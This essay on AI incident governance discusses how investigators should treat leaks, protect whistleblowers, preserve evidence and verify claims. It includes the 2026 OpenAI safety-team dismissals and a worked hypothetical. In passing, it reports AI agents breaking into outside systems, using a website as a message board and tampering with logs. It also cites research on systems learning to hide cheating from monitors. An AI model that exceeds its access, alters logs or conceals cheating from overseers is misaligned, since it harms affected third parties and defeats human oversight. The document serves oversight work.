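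Companies can also restrict insiders through contracts. A confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is already public.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as pay. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

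Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it should not have been there. That may well be true, but departing staff could not have known that the company would never use the clause, and the threat alone could keep them quiet. Within days of the story, OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from the terms they had signed, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and said it would not cancel vested equity. It later published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. Former staff could now criticise OpenAI but still had to keep its confidential information secret.

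Press coverage, far more than the law, brought about this change. Vox's story also shows that silence from former employees can be weak evidence that they have nothing to criticise, as it was at OpenAI before May 2024.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged companies in an open letter not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That proviso is close to the first European condition for going public. The employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

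### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not describe the information.

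Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, whose staff took part in the outside review that August. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

On 8 October, the three fired researchers published a four-page letter denying that they had done anything wrong. They addressed it to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, Safety Advisory Group, and Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR or giving The Information its story about the Astra model. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and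 had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Each of the three also posted a separate account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out. The reason OpenAI gave him was his communication with METR, but he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted when she asked them to remove it. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

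OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. In its comments to Fortune, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The Journal correctly reported the dismissals, but its explanation may not fit all three people. Korbak's account supports that explanation, at least as far as what OpenAI told him. Balesni's work with other companies suggests another way that information could have left OpenAI. The reason Wang says she was given did not involve an outside organisation. OpenAI may have had three separate complaints that the public took to be the same one.

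Even if Korbak sent METR something without permission, that would have been neither a leak to the press or public nor a whistleblower report to a regulator. The law on insiders hardly covers disclosures to outside reviewers. Korbak could probably claim to be a covered employee in California, since his work included investigating a serious incident. But METR isn't on the state's list of recipients for protected disclosures, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. The law would protect him more clearly if he had warned his managers of a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal.

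This gap may soon matter to more people. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Employees will have to talk to those auditors. It can be hard to tell where an authorised conversation ends, and an employee who answers a question honestly could easily go beyond the agreed scope. During the August review, for example, some OpenAI researchers told the outside investigators about agents' behaviour in May, which was outside the agreed dates. OpenAI let the investigators publish those remarks, and nobody has said that they played any part in the dismissals.

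OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, who received it, which rules the three broke or whether the disclosures harmed anyone. Employment in California is generally at will, so a company can dismiss people without giving a reason. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but confidentiality terms may limit what it can say. A lawsuit would be the most likely way for the evidence to come out. Until then, OpenAI's claim that safety concerns played no part and Balesni's claim that they were the reason are equally hard to check.

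### How much secrecy companies need

Companies have good reasons to keep some information about incidents secret. A detailed account of how agents escaped a test could help attackers if the same weakness exists elsewhere. The California Legislature justified keeping incident reports confidential by finding that disclosing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Transcripts may also contain users' private conversations, so an insider who leaks them could expose people who have done nothing wrong.

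A leak meant to warn people about a risky design can also help rivals adopt it, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. After The Information described how OpenAI had built Astra, some safety experts worried that other companies would copy the technique. Companies may also become less willing to let outside reviewers in if they think staff will tell the reviewers more than the company has agreed to share.

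One reason to protect insiders is that they often see a problem before anyone else does. Companies can discourage them from speaking up in many ways, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her concerns would probably not have met California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the stricter burden of proof the state places on employers in such cases might not have applied. Her colleagues could not tell from her dismissal whether it was safe to object to the next launch.

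These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. Secrecy is most needed for security flaws, users' data and the details of a model's design, and much less for the fact that an incident happened, when staff noticed it and whether managers ignored a warning. An insider could have told the public that OpenAI's agents had used somebody else's website as a message board without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a rival. But under American law, an insider's protection depends mostly on who received the information and less on how sensitive it was, so OpenAI could lawfully have fired an engineer who told a reporter only that, just as it could have fired one who handed over the model's design.

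## Ways to handle early unofficial disclosures of AI incidents

A body that investigates AI incidents has to decide what to do with an insider's disclosure, whatever protection the law gives the insider. The United States has no standing body of this kind, but regulators in other fields have tried many of the options it would have.

### Whether a leak can open an inquiry

The investigating body could refuse to act until the company reports an incident or somebody proves harm. This would spare companies from answering rumours, but it would let them decide whether an inquiry starts. If the body fully investigated every leak, it would soon run out of staff.

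A two-stage process is a reasonable compromise. The US road safety regulator can open a "preliminary evaluation" in response to drivers' complaints, and it begins a longer engineering analysis only if the evidence supports one. As an invented example for AI, suppose an investigating body receives 100 serious-looking leaks a year, of which 30 are true. If a full investigation takes 300 working days of staff time, investigating every leak would take 30,000 days, or about 136 people working full time. If a five-day check catches 27 of the 30 true leaks and wrongly passes 7 of the 70 false ones, the checks and the remaining investigations would take 10,700 days, or about 49 people. The body would save almost two-thirds of the work but miss three real incidents, so it should keep the files and reopen a case if new evidence arrives.

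In the first hour after a leak appears, investigators rarely know who wrote it, so they have to judge it by its content. A leak is worth checking if it describes something serious and gives a time or a system that they can look up. Checking is more urgent if the company may soon delete the records.

Some leaks describe incidents that affect other countries, as when OpenAI's agents took over a German website. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a national authority should involve others, and proposed a set that countries could share.

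### Preserving records before checking the claim

A preservation order is most useful before anyone has verified the disclosure, because the evidence may not last. A company may delete its logs after 30 days, and it can accidentally destroy evidence sooner, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the service that held its agents' messages.

American investigators already have a similar power over phone and internet companies. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to keep particular records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order. Because the agency can't read the records in the meantime, acting on weak evidence is easier to justify.

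Broad orders to preserve data can be burdensome. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The obligation lasted until late September. An order based on an anonymous post should cover much less, perhaps a few test systems over two or three weeks, and should expire unless the body that issued it renews it.

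Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep an agent's activity logs and records of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. An agent may fail because a tool was unavailable, did not report errors or gave it more access than the task required. An order to preserve evidence should also cover the model itself, since OpenAI deactivated the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

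A preservation order cannot recover information that a company never recorded. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not let investigators trace events afterwards. Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI in *The Law of Stop* and found that none fully specified matters such as what a company must preserve when somebody halts a system. Perez wants authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence.

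### Checking claims without seeking the source

Once the records are safe, investigators can split the leak into separate claims and note, for each one, which record would look different if the claim were false. They should start with records held outside the company. If AI agents entered an outside system, its owner probably has logs, and a cloud provider may have some too.

Investigators don't need the leaker's name for this, but they can easily reveal it by accident. If they ask for the minutes of a particular meeting, the company learns that one of the few people in the room probably talked. Requesting all the safety team's incident records from that fortnight would reveal much less. Those records take longer to read and may include private messages that have nothing to do with the case, but they can turn up things the leaker never knew, such as the earlier warnings that OpenAI's staff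 had missed.

Police often keep a few details of a crime out of the news, and investigators of AI incidents could do the same after a leak. If a witness then mentions an unpublished detail unprompted, they can't have learned it from news coverage.

Some leaked claims are about events that left no record. If a leaker says that a manager told staff in a corridor to keep quiet, investigators can only interview the people who were there. They may have to leave the claim unsettled, and they shouldn't try to settle it by identifying the leaker.

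### A confidential channel for the leaker

The leaker may know which document is missing or what a confusing one means, so the body should offer a safe way to get in touch. A web form that accepts anonymous tips is the cheapest option, but in NAVEX's hotline data, fewer than a third of anonymous reporters returned to the system. The body could give each person a code to resume the conversation, so that investigators can ask questions without learning the person's name.

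Who runs the channel also matters. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name. The system does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, and an AI channel would need similar limits.

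Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that an office for AI whistleblowers would work better if it paid rewards, protected people from retaliation, accepted anonymous reports and advised people before they reported. The advice would be especially useful in California, where an employee can easily lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. However, a study of 30 known whistleblowers can't show how many false reports the rewards would attract.

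Confidentiality can also mislead investigators. If the person who wrote the public post reports through the confidential channel too, investigators may mistake one source for two.

### What to tell the public and how to correct it

If an investigating body says nothing until it has finished its investigation, it won't spread a false claim, but the leak may be the only account available for months. The body could instead publish a short note that lists the claims already circulating and labels each one.

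| Label | When the body should use it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has finished checking the claim | – |
| Corroborated | Evidence that does not come from the leaker supports it | Other outlets repeating the story |
| Refuted | Reliable evidence contradicts it | A company's denial, or a search of records that might not have shown the event |

An official note draws attention to a claim even if it labels the claim "unverified", so the body should publish a note only when the leak has already reached a wide audience. The note should repeat nothing that isn't already public and should not name anyone. The US Navy's treatment of Clayton Hartwig after the USS Iowa explosion shows how hard it is to withdraw an accusation.

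Some labels will turn out to be wrong. When the body changes one, it should leave the old wording visible and give the date and reason, so that people who relied on the first version can see what to reconsider. Frequent corrections may make the body look careless, and a company's critics and defenders could each quote the version they prefer. But an uncorrected mistake can do harm for much longer, as Microsoft's account of its stolen key did.

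The body could also require companies to correct their own statements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to investigate serious incidents but doesn't specifically require them to report what they find. The voluntary code partly fills this gap for developers of general-purpose models.

### Confidentiality for participants and a bar on hunting for sources

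A company that takes part in an investigation will see evidence before the public does. The investigating body could forbid the company to speak until the final report is published, but the company may need to warn customers and will want to answer accusations in the press. American air accident rules make an exception that lets a party to the investigation use what it learns to fix a danger. A body that investigates AI incidents could copy that exception and attach the company's replies to the body's own public notes.

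Rival labs may have the most relevant expertise, but they would learn how a competitor's model works. The body could use experts from universities and government institutes instead, although fewer of them have worked with the largest models.

A case at Barclays shows why a ban on trying to identify sources may be necessary. In 2016, the bank received anonymous letters criticising a recent senior hire, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, had security staff try, unsuccessfully, to identify the author. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

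A narrow rule would bar investigators from trying to identify the leaker and bar the company from using the investigators' questions to do so. A broader rule would bar the company from searching for the leaker at all while the investigation continues. The company could fairly object that whoever took an incident log may also have taken customer data or the model's weights. The investigating body could let a separate security team look for stolen data, as long as the team gives no names to the managers under investigation. Even this would be hard to enforce, because a manager can guess who talked without a search.

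### One anonymous post over 30 days

Suppose someone posts anonymously on a technology forum at 09:00 on 10 March. The writer says that AI agents a lab was testing entered a parcel company's system late on 3 March and copied customer records. The writer adds that the lab's staff noticed on 5 March and that managers decided not to tell the parcel company, and attaches a screenshot of what looks like the lab's activity log.

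The body doesn't know whether the post is true, so it does the same things on the first day either way:

- 09:20: The duty officer saves the post and splits it into four claims: the entry, the copying, the date staff noticed and the managers' decision.
- 09:50: The officer opens a preliminary check. The claims are serious and specific, and the lab deletes its logs after 30 days, so the logs from 3 March would disappear on 2 April.
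- 10:30: The body orders the lab to preserve its test logs, incident messages and model versions from 24 February onwards.
- 11:00: An investigator warns the parcel company and asks it to look for unusual access in the first week of March. The investigator does not show it the screenshot.
- 16:00: Newspapers have picked up the story, so the body publishes a note that labels all four claims unverified and explains how to use the confidential channel.

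After that, the two versions diverge.

| Date | If the post is true | If the post is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The parcel company finds an unfamiliar login at 23:40 on 3 March | The parcel company finds nothing unusual |
| 12 March | The lab's network records show a connection to the same server at the same minute, so the body marks the entry corroborated | Neither the lab's records nor its cloud provider's show a connection, so the body marks the entry refuted |
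| 15 March | Someone uses the channel to give the number of an internal report, which the lab's staff had opened on 5 March | Someone sends a second screenshot, which names a server that the lab retired in January |
| 19 March | A new note says that the agents opened 40 customer records | A new note says that the lab has never used the log format in the first screenshot |
| 26 March | A dated correction raises the number to 400, after the parcel company checks a second server | A dated correction says that the lab did use the format, but stopped in January |
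| 9 April | The body publishes its factual report | The body publishes its factual report |

If the post is true, the report confirms the entry and the date on which staff noticed it. It says the agents opened 400 records but investigators found no sign of copying, so the leaker was wrong about that claim or exaggerated it. Messages show that managers had discussed telling the parcel company but had not done so by 10 March. The report leaves the fourth claim unsettled because the messages don't show whether the managers had decided against it or were still arguing. It also leaves the cause to a longer investigation, for which the lab must keep the model and the logs. Without the order on the first morning, the lab would have deleted the logs a week before the report came out.

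If the post is a forgery, the report lists the records that investigators checked and explains why a real entry would have appeared in them. The searches on 11 and 12 March are the strongest evidence. If there were a 10% chance that both searches would miss a real entry, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability that the entry was real from 30% to about 4%. The fake screenshots are weaker evidence, because somebody could forge evidence of a real event. Investigators should also check whether the lab had a different incident that night, since a false story can grow out of a true one.

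The body then lifts the preservation order. It doesn't guess publicly who made the forgery. It can give the police evidence of deliberate fraud, but it should still protect anyone who forwarded the screenshots in good faith. The lab has lost some staff time and spent about two days under public suspicion.

### Dangerous details

An account of how AI agents got into a system could help somebody else get in. Software flaws raise a similar problem. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and word gets out before PHP's developers release a fix. Some site owners might have to limit access to their sites until then.

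Even a vague warning about a software flaw would help attackers. Anyone who hears that PHP has a critical flaw knows where to look, and AI makes the search faster. News of an incident reveals much less. A reader who learns that agents entered a parcel company's system doesn't know how they did it, but the company's customers may need the news to protect themselves. The body can therefore ask leakers and journalists to withhold the method until there is a fix, without asking them to hide the incident. If agents got in through a flaw in a particular product, the request should also cover the product's name.

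The delay needs a limit, or a company could keep the method secret by never finishing the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The limit should be shorter if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps the information from defenders.

The investigating body probably couldn't force newspapers to wait, and it shouldn't try to. Britain has long used voluntary notices to ask editors not to publish certain military and intelligence details. A similar request about an AI incident would be more persuasive if the body had already confirmed the incident, since editors would have less reason to suspect a cover-up.

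OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* follows the usual practice for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI generally reports them privately to the software's maker and avoids public trackers by default. Private reporting makes sense for software flaws, but if a company handled break-ins by its own agents the same way, the public might not hear of them until the company was ready.

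### Objections to acting on leaks

If a public post brings investigators within an hour while a confidential report waits in a queue, insiders will learn to post publicly. The investigating body can reduce this incentive by responding to both equally fast and telling confidential reporters what it has done. If it pays rewards, it should pay them only for reports made through the confidential channel. Some insiders will still go public because they don't trust the authorities, and occasionally their distrust will be justified.

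Companies may also become less candid if any leak can lead to an inquiry. Their staff might write less down, or lawyers might attend every conversation. One remedy is to separate a company's incident reports from decisions about its liability. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the European Union should do this for AI and set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation has. American law bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's findings on probable cause as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk of being candid but not remove it.

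An investigating body could also ask for lower penalties for companies that report first, and credit them in its public notes. Research on AI models suggests this approach. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that punishing a system only for the cheating a monitor detects can teach it to conceal its cheating. This happens when the lower chance of detection outweighs the disadvantages of hiding. Rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task can remove the advantage of concealment. Companies aren't trained this way, but they face a similar incentive.

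Newspapers would cover a dramatic leak even without a public note, and a note at least shows readers which parts nobody has checked. Some companies will still call the notes trial by press, and some readers will remember only the company's name. If a claim is refuted, the body should publish the refutation as prominently as the original note, but this won't fully repair the damage.

Rivals or investors betting against a company could also invent an incident just before a product launch or a sale of shares, when two days of suspicion could be very expensive. The body can't stop people from posting lies, but a quick check can shorten the time a lie goes unanswered. If somebody posted dozens of fakes a week, investigators could start with claims that name a victim, because the victim's own logs may settle them within a day or two.

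Anyone can now use AI to make a convincing log or internal email in minutes, so investigators should treat a screenshot as a claim that needs checking, however authentic it looks. It is much easier to fake a picture of a company's records than to fake the records on its servers. The harder cases will mix real and false material, such as a genuine project name with an invented event, so investigators should check each claim separately.

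AI also makes it easier for a company to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". A company or its AI agents could also alter the company's logs before it hands them over. As Hochberg notes, OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed in the Hugging Face case affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but a more capable agent might be able to alter those logs.

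As one protection, labs can calculate a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each day's logs and deposit it with an outside organisation. If anyone later changed even one character, the logs would no longer match the deposited hash. The organisation never sees the logs, so users lose no privacy. But the method can't detect entries that were false from the start or events the system never recorded.

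### What current proposals provide

Most proposals for handling AI incidents concentrate on reports that people send to an authority. The proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University comes fairly close to covering leaks. It combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on incidents outside the mandatory rules, and a citizen channel open to everyone, including insiders and outside researchers. It also calls for an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The agency would learn of a newspaper story only if someone reported it or the agency looked for such stories itself.

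The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for a national database where companies could report incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and the Center for Data Innovation have also supported a database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Investigators could use it to compare a leak with earlier cases, but a company that wants to hide an incident is unlikely to report it voluntarily. The Future Society has since proposed six pillars of infrastructure for incidents that cross borders, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026).

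The Federation of American Scientists has designed a reporting hub that would cover situations likely to cause harm as well as confirmed harms. That scope suits leaks, because insiders often know about near misses that have no victim to report them. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the government to collect incident reports and investigate the root causes of major incidents.

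*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a company to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand information and order all relevant AI companies to improve their safety procedures. A leak could be useful under this system even if it revealed nothing about the cause, because an insider who knew when staff first noticed the incident could show that the company had reported it late.

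Congress is considering boards that could investigate AI incidents, including one proposed in a bipartisan bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Hochberg wants an independent body to receive reports of incidents, companies' fixes and outside checks on those fixes. Company staff could add to these reports by saying when a fix had only hidden the problem, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover.

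*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how outside evaluators working inside AI companies would raise serious concerns, first with a senior employee responsible for safety, then with an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, with the government. Their contracts would include exceptions to confidentiality, and neither the company nor their own employer could punish them for reporting a danger to the authorities. These protections wouldn't cover a leak to the press, but they might make one less likely. They would also help fill the gap in protection for people who work between a company and its regulators. But while such assessments remain voluntary, a company can refuse to agree to reporting outside the company.

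OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, after outsiders exposed the German wiki incident. In releasing it, the company wrote that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Fried and Sabin reported that any employee may flag a suspected case, and that OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

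Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, but these are often the cases that outsiders most need to know about, as the wiki's moderator did. OpenAI says it may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it did so routinely. But the process Fried and Sabin describe starts with an employee and leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders. It includes no independent check when the first news comes from a leak that those leaders dispute.

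OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* promises employees protection from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and asks them to use the channels it lists. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy's publication a meaningful step but warned that a policy alone doesn't make internal reporting safe. It recommends that insiders get legal advice as early as possible. An investigating body could make that easier by paying for independent lawyers, so insiders can learn what the law protects before deciding whether to post anything.
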